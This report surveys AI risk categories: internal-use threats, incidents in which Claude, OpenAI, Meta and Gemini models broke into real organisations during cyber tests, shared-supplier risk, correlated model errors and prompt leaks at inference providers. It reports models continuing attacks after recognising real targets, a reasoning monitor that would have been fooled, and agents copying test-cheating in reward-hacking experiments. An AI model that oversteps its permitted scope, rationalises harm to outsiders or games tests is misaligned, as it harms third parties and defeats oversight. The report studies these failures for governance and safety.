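A company can also lose control of its internal tools without an attack. Bonifield, a reporter for The Verge, describes how a Meta engineer used an internal AI agent to analyse a colleague's technical question. The agent gave inaccurate advice, and for almost two hours employees had unauthorized access to company and user data. Meta said nobody mishandled user data.

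Outside testers are another possible target because developers give some of them early access to models. In May 2026, attackers probed METR's public-facing systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR treated the attempt as a near miss and increased its spending on security.

### Two threats and three outcomes

Delaney and colleagues wrote their guide for companies that have to report on risks from internal use of their models. The guide covers unreleased models and in-house versions of public models that have extra capabilities, wider access or weaker filters. Few outsiders can examine these models, which may have access to code, security controls and weights. They are often more capable than anything the company sells. Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for six weeks before the company announced it, and OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before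 its launch.

The guide names two threats. In autonomous AI misbehaviour, a model takes harmful actions on its own initiative. In an insider threat, an employee or contractor misuses, steals or alters a model, perhaps with outside help. Either threat can lead to three outcomes:

- sabotage of the company's AI research, including safety research and the training of later models
- catastrophic misuse, such as a large-scale cyberattack or the development of a biological weapon
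- theft of the weights

For each threat, Delaney and colleagues ask about means, motive and opportunity. A company that considers a model safe because the model could not evade monitoring is relying on a lack of means, and that argument weakens as models improve. Access controls limit opportunity, but the company has to keep testing whether people or models can get past them. Delaney and colleagues expect motive to matter most in the long run, but it is difficult to measure because a model may behave well only during tests.

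The guide excludes outside hackers unless they work with an insider, on the grounds that an internal model's weights are probably no easier to steal than those of a model already on sale. It also excludes unintentional errors, such as faulty code from a model that was not capable enough for the task. Meta's data exposure would therefore not count, since the agent was wrong but has not been reported to be hostile. Cisco's supply-chain taxonomy has a similar gap.

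Companies publish their own rules for severe risks in documents called safety frameworks. Delaney and colleagues cite three:

| Framework | Passage on internal risk | Nearest threat in the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version of February 2026) | A threshold for models with opportunities for high-stakes sabotage | AI misbehaviour |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3.0) | Precautions for internal uses where a model might undermine human control | AI misbehaviour |
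| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Safeguards against malicious people inside or outside the company, and against misaligned models | Both, plus outside attackers |

A misaligned model behaves in ways its developer does not intend. All three passages cover misalignment, but only OpenAI's mentions malicious people. Delaney and colleagues also describe insider threats as a gap in current reporting and ask for more information about them than companies usually provide.

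Frameworks often set thresholds by what a model can do, not by who might cause harm or what they might damage. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some internal work on a model called Astra in August, after the model reached a critical threshold for carrying out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. A capability threshold can therefore protect a company's operations even if the framework has no category for them. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules after one of its tests went wrong that summer, so their wording may soon change.

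### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model on another model's answers. Developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models, which is an accepted practice. The dispute is over companies that use it to copy a competitor's model without permission. They do this by collecting very large numbers of answers that any customer could get, without ever obtaining the model's weights.

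The most obvious victim is the developer, which paid for the research and then has to compete with a cheaper product that learned from its model. Khan and Prithula's scheme would classify this as damage to a company's intellectual property.

Some people would call this copying only a commercial loss. They would leave a breach of the terms of service to contract law and keep it off a list of AI risks. The developer's systems still work, its weights are still secret, and the copier may have paid for every answer. Customers may benefit from lower prices. On this view, large developers are also in a weak position to complain, because they trained their own models on other people's writing, often without asking.

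The case for treating distillation as a safety risk resembles the case for treating stolen weights as one. A copy may gain much of the original's skill without its safeguards, and the original developer can neither monitor the copy nor withdraw it. Anthropic uses the term "distillation attacks", which frames the practice as a security threat. Delaney and colleagues also raise an indirect risk. Even if every copy were harmless, developers that fear helping competitors may keep their strongest models for internal use, where outsiders can't examine them.

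The safety risk from a copied model depends largely on how many dangerous abilities the copier can obtain through the original's ordinary answers. If the original refuses to help design weapons, it supplies no weapon designs for the copy to learn from. But a copy could learn programming from harmless exercises, and its users could then apply that skill to an attack. Comparing how well the two models perform dangerous tasks, and how often each refuses them, would help settle a particular case. Without such a comparison, an incident record can state the commercial loss as a harm but should list the safety problem as a hazard of unknown size. The safety argument is much stronger for a model that its developer considers too dangerous to sell without filters than for one that writes advertisements.

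### Tests that harmed strangers

Developers test whether a model can break into computer systems by letting it try on practice machines. In a common exercise called capture the flag, the model has to retrieve a piece of information from a fictional target. Developers often switch off the filters that normally block such work, so safety depends heavily on keeping the model inside the practice network.

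On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test and entered Hugging Face's systems. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the models were looking for the answers to the test. San Francisco public broadcaster KQED reports that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

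The disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. In August, while collecting records for METR, staff found a fourth, which dated from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

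#### The misconfiguration

An outside company, Irregular, had built all the test environments. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, but the environments were connected to the internet. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic's instructions also did not state which systems the models could attack. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites a source who said that Irregular and the AI companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards.

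| Claude model | Harm to outsiders | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Took user data from a company and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, and entered a security company's database | Kept stating that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Entered an unrelated organisation's systems | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |
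| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |

None of these organisations had agreed to take part. By July 30 Anthropic had reached two of the first three, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The security company was not a target, but one of its systems had installed the package during a routine search for malware.

#### What Anthropic concluded

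In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. It argued that the models had attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of the exercise. Anthropic changed its mind in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), admitting that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

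The September assessment identifies two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and recklessness, in which it persists with a task even when that could cause harm. Anthropic restarted the models from points in the original records and changed the evidence they saw. When Mythos 5 saw clearer signs that the systems were real, it acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was much less likely to continue once Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal model's decision to stop may have been due to chance, since it kept attacking in most of the repeated runs.

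Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no cooperation between models and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. It therefore described the behaviour as a more severe form of problems it already knew about. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. These rates may not carry over to real systems, because the targets in this version were simulated.

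Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. Better behaviour by the models would also have prevented most of the harm, so the operational explanation is valid but incomplete, and a record that allowed only one cause would omit the other. The company's monitoring also needs improvement. One of its newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it would have classified the systems as simulated based on that reasoning. A separate monitor that blocks actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably in tests.

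#### What Meta and Google confirmed

Meta confirmed a similar incident on August 5 (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Its model Muse Spark had gained internet access and entered another company's systems. Meta blamed the internet access on a misconfiguration by Irregular, in a statement quoted in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026). It promised a full retrospective once it had the facts (Osmonbekov, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026).

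On September 18, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a May test that Irregular had also run. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports Google's position that the model stopped after determining that the companies were real, that it caused no damage, and that its behaviour was not misalignment.

Google's model may have behaved better than some of Anthropic's, or the two companies may use the word "misalignment" differently. Anthropic first reached a conclusion close to Google's and needed weeks of experiments to overturn it, so a short statement is weak evidence that Gemini had no similar problem.

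Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, told Osmonbekov that she was surprised by how long the developers took to detect the behaviour. In an August letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called such misconfigurations unacceptable and asked for federal rules on testing, containment and disclosure.

The incidents do not fit easily into the April guide by Delaney and colleagues. The guide defines autonomous misbehaviour as pursuing goals contrary to the developer's intentions, but these models attacked outsiders while trying to finish the exercise they had been given. The incidents also match none of the guide's three outcomes, because nobody sabotaged research or stole weights, and the damage was far from catastrophic. A fourth outcome, for smaller harms to outside organisations, would cover them.

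### What developers have to disclose

The public learned of some of these incidents much faster than others. Anthropic published its first account six days after finding the three incidents. Irregular told Sabin that it had notified all the relevant developers in late July, but Google did not publicly confirm its incidents until about seven weeks later, after The Wall Street Journal reported them.

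California's main law on the subject, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025. The framework must cover models that only employees use, including the risk that a model will get around the company's internal oversight (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Delaney and colleagues note that the law sets no minimum standard for these frameworks, although companies must follow the ones they publish.

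Developers must also send Cal OES, the state's emergency office, summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. The office's page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* gives the timetable as every three months or another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. According to a California Assembly analysis, lawmakers removed internal-use assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential. The public can still read how a company plans to assess these risks.

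SB 53 separately requires developers to report serious incidents, but a state official said that OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face did not meet the threshold, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. From January 2027, the state must publish a yearly summary of reported incidents with the companies' names removed, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. A similar breach might not appear in the summary because it might not have to be reported.

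New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. Arnold and Llerena criticize some state laws for limiting the sharing of internal-use reports, because federal officials may be better able to act on a national security threat. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way of trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving the government power to check them. According to the paper, California still has to strengthen its capacity for such checks and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

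The European Union's rules require more detail, but it is less clear how far they apply to internal use. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks from developing and using them. According to Delaney and colleagues, the Act does not specify whether purely internal use counts. But as of April 2026, the EU's Code of Practice, which explains how developers can comply with the Act, defined "use" to include a developer's own use of a model. It also required protection against insiders and against models that sabotage work or copy themselves outside the developer's systems.

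Companies that sign the Code must tell the European AI Office how they have used a model and expect to use it, including any role in building, overseeing or testing other models. They must also describe their security measures and justify their view that the remaining risks are acceptable. Developers that don't sign must still show that they comply with the Act. Because these reports go to the AI Office, a regulator may know much more than the public, as in California.

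Much of what the public knows about harms to developer operations comes from reports that companies chose to publish and from outsiders they chose to admit. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed parts of it, though the reviewers say it removed nothing and their conclusions did not change. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reports a broader arrangement from October. METR also has permission to interview employees about confidential matters for its investigation of the four Claude incidents.

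OpenAI set narrower terms for the inquiry into its own breach. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to examining 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked.

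## Risks that spread across organisations

Anthropic, Meta and Google each had a model break into third parties' systems during a test, and all three had used the same contractor, Irregular. In records sorted by victim, these incidents would look like separate problems at three developers. People would notice the shared contractor only by comparing the companies, and categories for ecosystem-level and systemic risk are meant to encourage that comparison.

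### Reach and size

NIST places a risk at the ecosystem level when it extends "beyond a single system or organizational context". Its examples include many employers or lenders relying on one model, and effects on labour markets and creative work. The classification depends on how far a harm spreads rather than how severe it is, so even a terrible harm does not qualify if it stays within a single hospital.

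The EU's AI Act also considers size in its definition of systemic risk, which *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) quotes in full. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the organisations that build, supply and use the models.

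A risk can fit NIST's ecosystem level without being systemic under the Act, and the reverse is also possible. If 200 dental practices use the same model for bookings and it double-books some patients, the problem fits NIST's ecosystem level because it crosses organisations, but it is too small and ordinary for the Act. Suppose instead that one person uses one advanced model to help make a biological weapon. The Act's explanatory text lists this among possible systemic risks, while NIST's suggested grouping puts weapons information under misuse by humans. The LiteLLM compromise fits NIST's definition better, because it reached many companies but came from ordinary software rather than a model's capabilities.

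Uuk and colleagues adopt the Act's definition of systemic risk, which they summarise as large-scale threats to entire societies or economies. They screened 1,781 academic documents, kept 86, and used those to identify 50 sources of systemic risk and 13 categories: control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare. No category specifically covers the failure of a shared supplier. A long cloud outage might fit under "economy", but only if it did enough damage.

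Uuk and colleagues also point out that "systemic risk" has an older meaning in finance, the possible collapse of a whole financial system through connected failures. This meaning requires both reach and size, because the failure must spread and must be large enough to cause a collapse. NIST's footnote adds to the confusion because it lists "ecosystem", "societal" and "systemic" as names for the same group of risks.

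### One supplier, many customers

The simplest way for harm to reach many organisations is through a supplier they share. Suppose 500 clinics buy transcription from 20 vendors, each serving 25 clinics, and 15 of the vendors send their requests to the same inference provider. If that provider goes down, 375 clinics lose transcription, though none of them has a contract with it. A backup vendor may not help, because if an affected clinic picks one at random from the other 19, there is a 74% chance that it has failed too. A malicious update, such as the one to LiteLLM, can also spread through a shared supplier without interrupting anyone's service.

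Cen and colleagues looked for such dependencies with their map of about 9,700 organisations. They started from 36 providers of large models and searched Google for each one's partnerships, deals and investments, month by month, from November 2022 to October 2026. They then used a language model to extract pairs of organisations from more than 13,000 news articles, press releases, company blogs and other public documents, and to label the type and direction of each link. For most of their analysis, they dropped organisations that appeared fewer than three times, which left 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links.

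The table shows how concentrated the established links between companies were.

| Links | Companies | Share of links held by the top 10% | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,677 | 80.0% | 51 |
| Investment | 2,020 | 72.8% | 83 |
| Supply of goods and services | 1,705 | 79.2% | 40 |
| Computing and hardware | 740 | 85.5% | 18 |
| Data | 559 | 71.1% | 38 |
| Models | 1,204 | 84.6% | 28 |

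Cen and colleagues calculate the last column by squaring each company's share of the links, adding the squares, and dividing 1 by the total. Ten companies with equal shares would give 10. By this measure, the 740 companies in computing and hardware are about as concentrated as 18 companies with equal shares.

The number of links does not measure how hard a company would be to replace. The chip manufacturer TSMC is not among the 15 most connected organisations, but it ranks first among suppliers for how far upstream it is. Cen and colleagues also grouped organisations that share many of the same partners, and counted how many partners each had outside its group. In computing and hardware, NVIDIA had the most, with 165, followed by AMD with 48. A failure at NVIDIA could therefore spread well beyond its group.

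Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising, but the trend depends on the measure. The top 10% of companies held a growing share of links after 2023, although the number of companies also grew. The number of equally linked companies that would give the same level of concentration rose too, which by itself would indicate less concentration.

The choice of starting points probably affects these results more than anything else. All 15 of the most connected organisations were on the original list of 36. A search that begins with OpenAI will find many links to OpenAI and few between two makers of chip materials. Cen and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They also searched only in English and could not see private deals or pages behind paywalls. They counted links without measuring their value, and they expect shares based on revenue to show even more concentration.

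Individual entries seem more reliable. Cen and colleagues checked 50 at random and found 45 correct in every field they examined. Of the other five, they could not check four, and one described an established relationship as proposed. The map is therefore good evidence that particular links exist, but weaker evidence of how concentrated the industry is. It also doesn't record how quickly a customer could switch suppliers, which would largely determine how much damage a supplier's failure did.

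### The same mistake many times

Algorithmic monoculture means that many organisations rely on the same model, so their errors coincide. Suppose three banks use one model to assess loans, and it underestimates the income of people with several part-time jobs. Each bank makes only a few bad decisions among thousands, but if one wrongly refuses an applicant for this reason, the other two will too.

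Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, measure such overlaps with a table called a failure matrix. It has a row for each person and a column for each system, as in this invented example:

| Person | System A | System B | System C | Failed by all? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amira | Wrong | Right | Right | No |
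| Ben | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Yes |
| Chloe | Right | Right | Wrong | No |
| Dev | Right | Right | Right | No |

In a table with a column for each system and a row for each person, each column gives a system's error rate, and each row shows whether a person had any alternative when one system failed them. Ordinary accuracy tests report only the columns. Two sets of systems can have identical error rates even if one set spreads its mistakes over many people and the other fails the same few people every time.

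Toups and colleagues compare the share of people whom every system failed with the share expected if the systems failed independently, which is the product of their error rates. If three systems each fail 10% of people, the expected share is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%. If all three actually fail the same 4% of people, that is forty times the expected share. Among 100,000 applicants, 4,000 people would have no alternative, rather than the expected 100.

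These numbers are close to a real case. Toups and colleagues used an audit of commercial AI systems from 2020 to 2022 that tested three systems on each of eleven datasets. On a dataset called SHOP, where the systems judged whether texts were positive or negative, their error rates were 7.8%, 9.5% and 12.2%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong on about 0.09% of the texts. They were all wrong on 3.9%, about 43 times as many. The overlap exceeded the independent rate on all eleven datasets, even though the three systems came from different companies.

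The ratio of actual to expected shared failures can be misleading by itself. On one speech dataset, all three systems failed on 0.2% of recordings, roughly 200 times the expected share. On one set of faces, all three misread the emotion in 18.1% of images, but that was only about five times the expected share because each system made so many errors. A useful report would give both the ratio and the percentage.

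Improving a system did not necessarily help the people whom every system failed. When one system improved, on average only 10% of the errors it corrected were ones that both other systems also made, although these shared errors made up 27% of those it could have corrected. In one year, Amazon's system corrected 78 shared errors on one dataset and introduced another 78.

#### Measurements on language models

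Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 language models. In one set of tests with four possible answers, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the three wrong answers at random. Errors coincided more often among accurate models, even those from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A customer who bought both models as a safeguard against errors would have gained almost nothing on those questions.

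Stronger models are more alike in some respects but not all. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that programs written by language models tend to fail on the same inputs, but that stronger models had more distinct failures. The difference may come from the tasks, since picking the same wrong option on a test is a different kind of error from writing programs that fail on the same input.

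In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models and found little diversity across 20 providers. They measured similarity partly by how well two models' answers compressed together as computer files, because a compressor can reuse patterns that the answers share. They then had groups of five models vote on test questions. The most diverse groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other equally capable groups.

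Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (October 2026, in *ClinEdge*) ran the most recent of these studies. They gave seven AI products 32 real patient cases, nearly all with medical images. All seven failed the same 11 cases. If their failures were independent, multiplying their failure rates would give an expected six shared failures. The set is small, and doctors chose cases with features they expected to mislead AI, so the result is a poor guide to routine medicine. It is still a good reason to doubt that a second chatbot provides an independent opinion on a hard case.

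#### Hard cases or a shared blind spot

Assuming independent failures may be the wrong baseline, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose one case in ten is hard, and each of three systems fails on 73% of the hard cases and 3% of the easy ones. Each system then fails on 10% of cases overall, so if failures were independent across all cases, the three would fail together on 0.1% of them. If failures are independent only within the hard and easy groups, all three fail together on about 3.9% of cases. Differences in difficulty alone can therefore explain almost all of a forty-fold excess.

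Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested this explanation on language models. After they adjusted for each question's difficulty, the excess agreement between models shrank substantially and in some cases became slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' answers. If every model has the same blind spot, this method will treat the affected questions as hard and hide the monoculture.

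Jo and colleagues found that OpenAI's models appeared unrelated when compared only with each other, but similar once models from other companies were included. They conclude that any measure of monoculture depends on the chosen baseline and on which models and questions the analyst includes. Toups and colleagues had kept the simpler baseline because how difficult a task is depends on who attempts it.

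A person whom every system fails is equally badly off whether the systems share a blind spot or the scan is too blurred for anyone to read, but the remedy differs. Using more varied models can help with a shared blind spot, while a blurred scan needs to be retaken. Replacing models with people would not necessarily help. When Toups and colleagues compared models with dermatologists on skin images, the dermatologists' successes and failures coincided more than the models' did. However, the models' results coincided more on images of darker skin, while the dermatologists' did not.

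### Behaviour that passes between agents

AI agents that read each other's work can pick up each other's behaviour. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that every correct program failed. An agent could pass only by cheating, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

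When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, and a program marked each submission as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating could spread from a single agent. Each agent worked on a problem for five rounds and saw the unlabelled code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 others were planted to always submit honest code. On the first problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

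Agents also cheated for reasons other than copying. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none did when the record was empty. These agents may have learned from the failures that honest work would not pass.

Catching a cheat did not reliably stop others from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. Warnings worked better if they came early. When a teammate warned about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record had already marked it as accepted. In the networks, warnings from the honest agents kept the cheating rate at 12% after three rounds.

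The results depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The networks used copies of a single OpenAI model, so they don't show how cheating would spread through a mixed population of models. The cheating in these networks also did not carry over to the next problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Every agent was part of the same experiment, so none of this cheating spread between real organisations. It could spread through anything that several companies' agents read and write, such as a public code repository. One company's agent might publish code that passes a faulty test, and another's might adopt it as a working solution. Vaid's experiments make this route plausible but do not show how common it is. The tasks were all programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted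 the first cheat.

When many agents behave badly at once, they may have copied each other, or they may share a tendency from training. Tieman and Markou cite OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, in which hundreds of agents coordinated harmful activity and few refused, as a warning that near-identical agents can fail together. Keeping agents apart should help if they learn bad behaviour from each other, but agents with a shared tendency may behave just as badly in isolation.

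### When sharing lowers the risk

Companies often choose the same supplier because it is good, and a well-tested supplier may fail much less often than smaller ones. Suppose 100 clinics each run their own system, and each system has a 2% chance of a serious failure in a year. On average, two clinics will have a failure each year. If all of them switch to one supplier with a 0.5% chance of failure, the average falls by three quarters, to 0.5 clinic failures a year, but when the supplier fails, all 100 clinics fail at once.

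Whether this exchange is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is for the clinics to fail together. Patients can go elsewhere when one clinic's system is down, but they may have nowhere to go if all the clinics are down. In this example, the shared supplier is the greater risk only if a simultaneous failure does more than four times as much harm per clinic as an isolated one. That could be true for emergency care but is unlikely for appointment reminders.

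Sharing a decision-making model across organisations involves similar trade-offs. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises two theoretical studies. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring method can look best to each organisation yet leave society worse off than less precise but independent judgements would. Peng and Garg found in 2024 that sharing can help applicants find suitable matches, but makes outcomes more variable for people at high risk.

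Kim and colleagues tested such predictions in simulated job markets, using language models to rank real CVs. Employers did best with the newest models, which were more accurate than randomly selected models but also more alike. Among the language-model options, employers did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model. Their gains therefore seem to come from accuracy rather than from sharing a model. Applicants who found jobs benefited when employers shared a single model, because these applicants tended to get more offers and could choose an employer they preferred.

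The average for successful applicants leaves out everyone who found no job. In another simulation, each employer interviewed its top quarter of applicants, and applicants were most likely to get no interviews when all employers used the same model. Even with 20 employers using different language models, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with an expected 0.3% if the employers' rankings had been random and unrelated. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so the gap does not show how many were rejected unfairly.

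## Why ecosystem-level risks are harder to detect and monitor

Kim and colleagues' simulation included all the employers, so they could count the applicants whom every employer rejected. In a real job market, each employer knows only which applicants it rejected. Applicants know about all their own rejections, but usually not which models the employers used.

Detection means noticing that something has happened, while monitoring means watching for it continuously. A journalist who investigates twenty employers once may detect that they all reject the same suitable people. Monitoring the problem would require new records from those employers every month, and these would have to stay comparable whenever an employer changed its software.

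### Partial views and missing baselines

Each organisation in a supply chain sees only its own part, so a pattern can be obvious to one company and unknown to the others. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular, the testing contractor, regarded the breaches at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as a single issue. The developers nevertheless disclosed their breaches separately, so someone who read only the first disclosure could not have known how many other developers were involved.

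Even an organisation that looks for a problem may not know what normal activity looks like. METR overlooked a thief's heavy use of its key partly because its own tests used the key just as heavily. A fault is even harder to detect when it affects many organisations slightly, as in this invented example.

Suppose 100 lenders use the same model, and each normally receives about 40 complaints a month about wrong refusals. If complaints arrive independently, each lender's monthly count typically varies by about 6 in either direction, which is the square root of 40. If a fault in the model adds two complaints a month at each lender, no lender will notice, because 42 is within the normal range. Across all 100 lenders, the expected total rises from 4,000 to 4,200, which is more than three times the total's typical variation of about 63. The increase would stand out to anyone who had the combined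 totals from before and after the fault began, but no lender has a reason to collect them.

A complaint often reveals harm to an individual user, because the user knows which product gave the answer. When harm spreads across several organisations, the first sign may appear at a company that did nothing wrong. After the breach at Northflank, for example, customers had to look for misuse in their accounts with AI providers. The public map of links between AI companies offers limited help in such cases because it omits private deals.

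Contracts and privacy rules also make it hard for companies to combine their records. A pharmacy, its gateway and its inference provider may each have a log of the same request. To find out where a prompt leaked, they would have to match their entries, but the pharmacy's log contains health information and the provider's contains other customers' traffic. A provider that deletes prompts as promised also cannot check later which ones an intruder copied. Even single models are becoming harder to monitor, as newer ones do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

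### Planted secrets in two million prompts

Dragos, which specialises in securing industrial systems, found a way to test the supply chain without access to anyone's logs. Between July and November 2026, it sent about two million prompts containing traceable secrets to widely used AI services (Moore, 2026, *Three breaches, endless leaks*).

Each prompt contained planted web links and login details that appeared nowhere else, which security researchers call canary tokens. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026), some were working keys to empty accounts on Amazon's cloud service, which logged every attempt to use them. If somebody used a key, Dragos could identify the prompt it came from, along with the model, the gateway and the privacy setting. Nobody processing the prompt legitimately had a reason to log in with the key, so its use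 was strong evidence that someone had read the prompt.

The Hacker News reports in *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) that attackers broke into three inference providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest breach began in mid-July. In the largest, the attackers took every request Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, including a couple of hundred keys. The provider was also handling real customers' requests then, so the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

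Dragos also saw somebody use secrets from two of the providers on a single rented server, which suggests that one attacker had broken into both. Dragos could discover this because it had sent prompts to both providers, but neither provider could have discovered it from its own logs, even with perfect monitoring.

Other prompts leaked without a break-in, through an inference marketplace where resellers compete to answer requests at the lowest price. Some resellers had turned on logging and collected what customers sent. The Hacker News reports that a gateway was forwarding some of its traffic to this marketplace without telling customers. Deployers can't monitor companies that they don't know are handling their requests. The gateway's operator has since told Dragos that it stopped. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes in all, and KBY Technologies reports that several hundred of them included a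 system Dragos could not identify.

Signs of these leaks appeared after very different delays. The table combines findings from the study with a related case at Together AI, another inference provider.

| Event | Time since the prompt |
|---|---|
| Thieves tested some of the keys they had taken | Within hours |
| Test links in prompts to models from MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, were opened | 40 to 130 hours |
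| Somebody posted a link from one prompt in a workplace chat | 24 days |
| A large US provider was still visiting a link from a single search request | More than two months |
| Together AI told customers about a leak of prompts | About four to five months |

The MiniMax figure comes from 송 (2026), *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다*, a Korean report on the warning that the gateway company OpenRouter emailed its users. A one-day test would have caught some of the stolen keys but missed everything else in the table.

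#### Zero data retention

Many providers offer zero data retention (ZDR), a setting under which they should not routinely store prompts and answers after processing them. In two of the three breaches, some of the stolen requests used this setting. Separately, a Chinese AI lab's systems visited the links in more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models. Among prompts marked ZDR or "no data collection", the share was about two-thirds.

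A provider's promise not to store prompts offers little protection from an intruder who copies them as they arrive. In the largest breach, some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the attacker was copying traffic as it entered the provider's systems. KBY Technologies notes that this is unconfirmed, but that if Dragos is right, a retention setting could not have protected those requests.

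Whether the setting works also depends on every company along the route. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (anoni.net community, 2026) explains that the setting binds only the company that receives the request, although every later company can also see the whole prompt. Prompts that Dragos sent to US hosts of the Chinese lab's models also led to visits from the lab's systems. A customer who deliberately chose a US host might therefore have been wrong about who could see the data.

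Dragos's study did not name the lab. The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Dragos has since identified the lab as MiniMax. In a notice on November 24, MiniMax said its security monitoring had extracted links from some requests, including ZDR requests, and automatically opened some of them. It said it had turned this off on the routes it had confirmed and deleted the links from its security logs. In the requests it checked, it found no sign that prompts or answers had reached third parties.

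An opened link is weaker evidence than a used key because security software may open links to check whether they are dangerous, so a visit does not prove that a person read the prompt. But a customer who had asked for no data collection would still object, since links can be private too. MiniMax has also deleted the stored links, which makes its explanation harder for outsiders to check.

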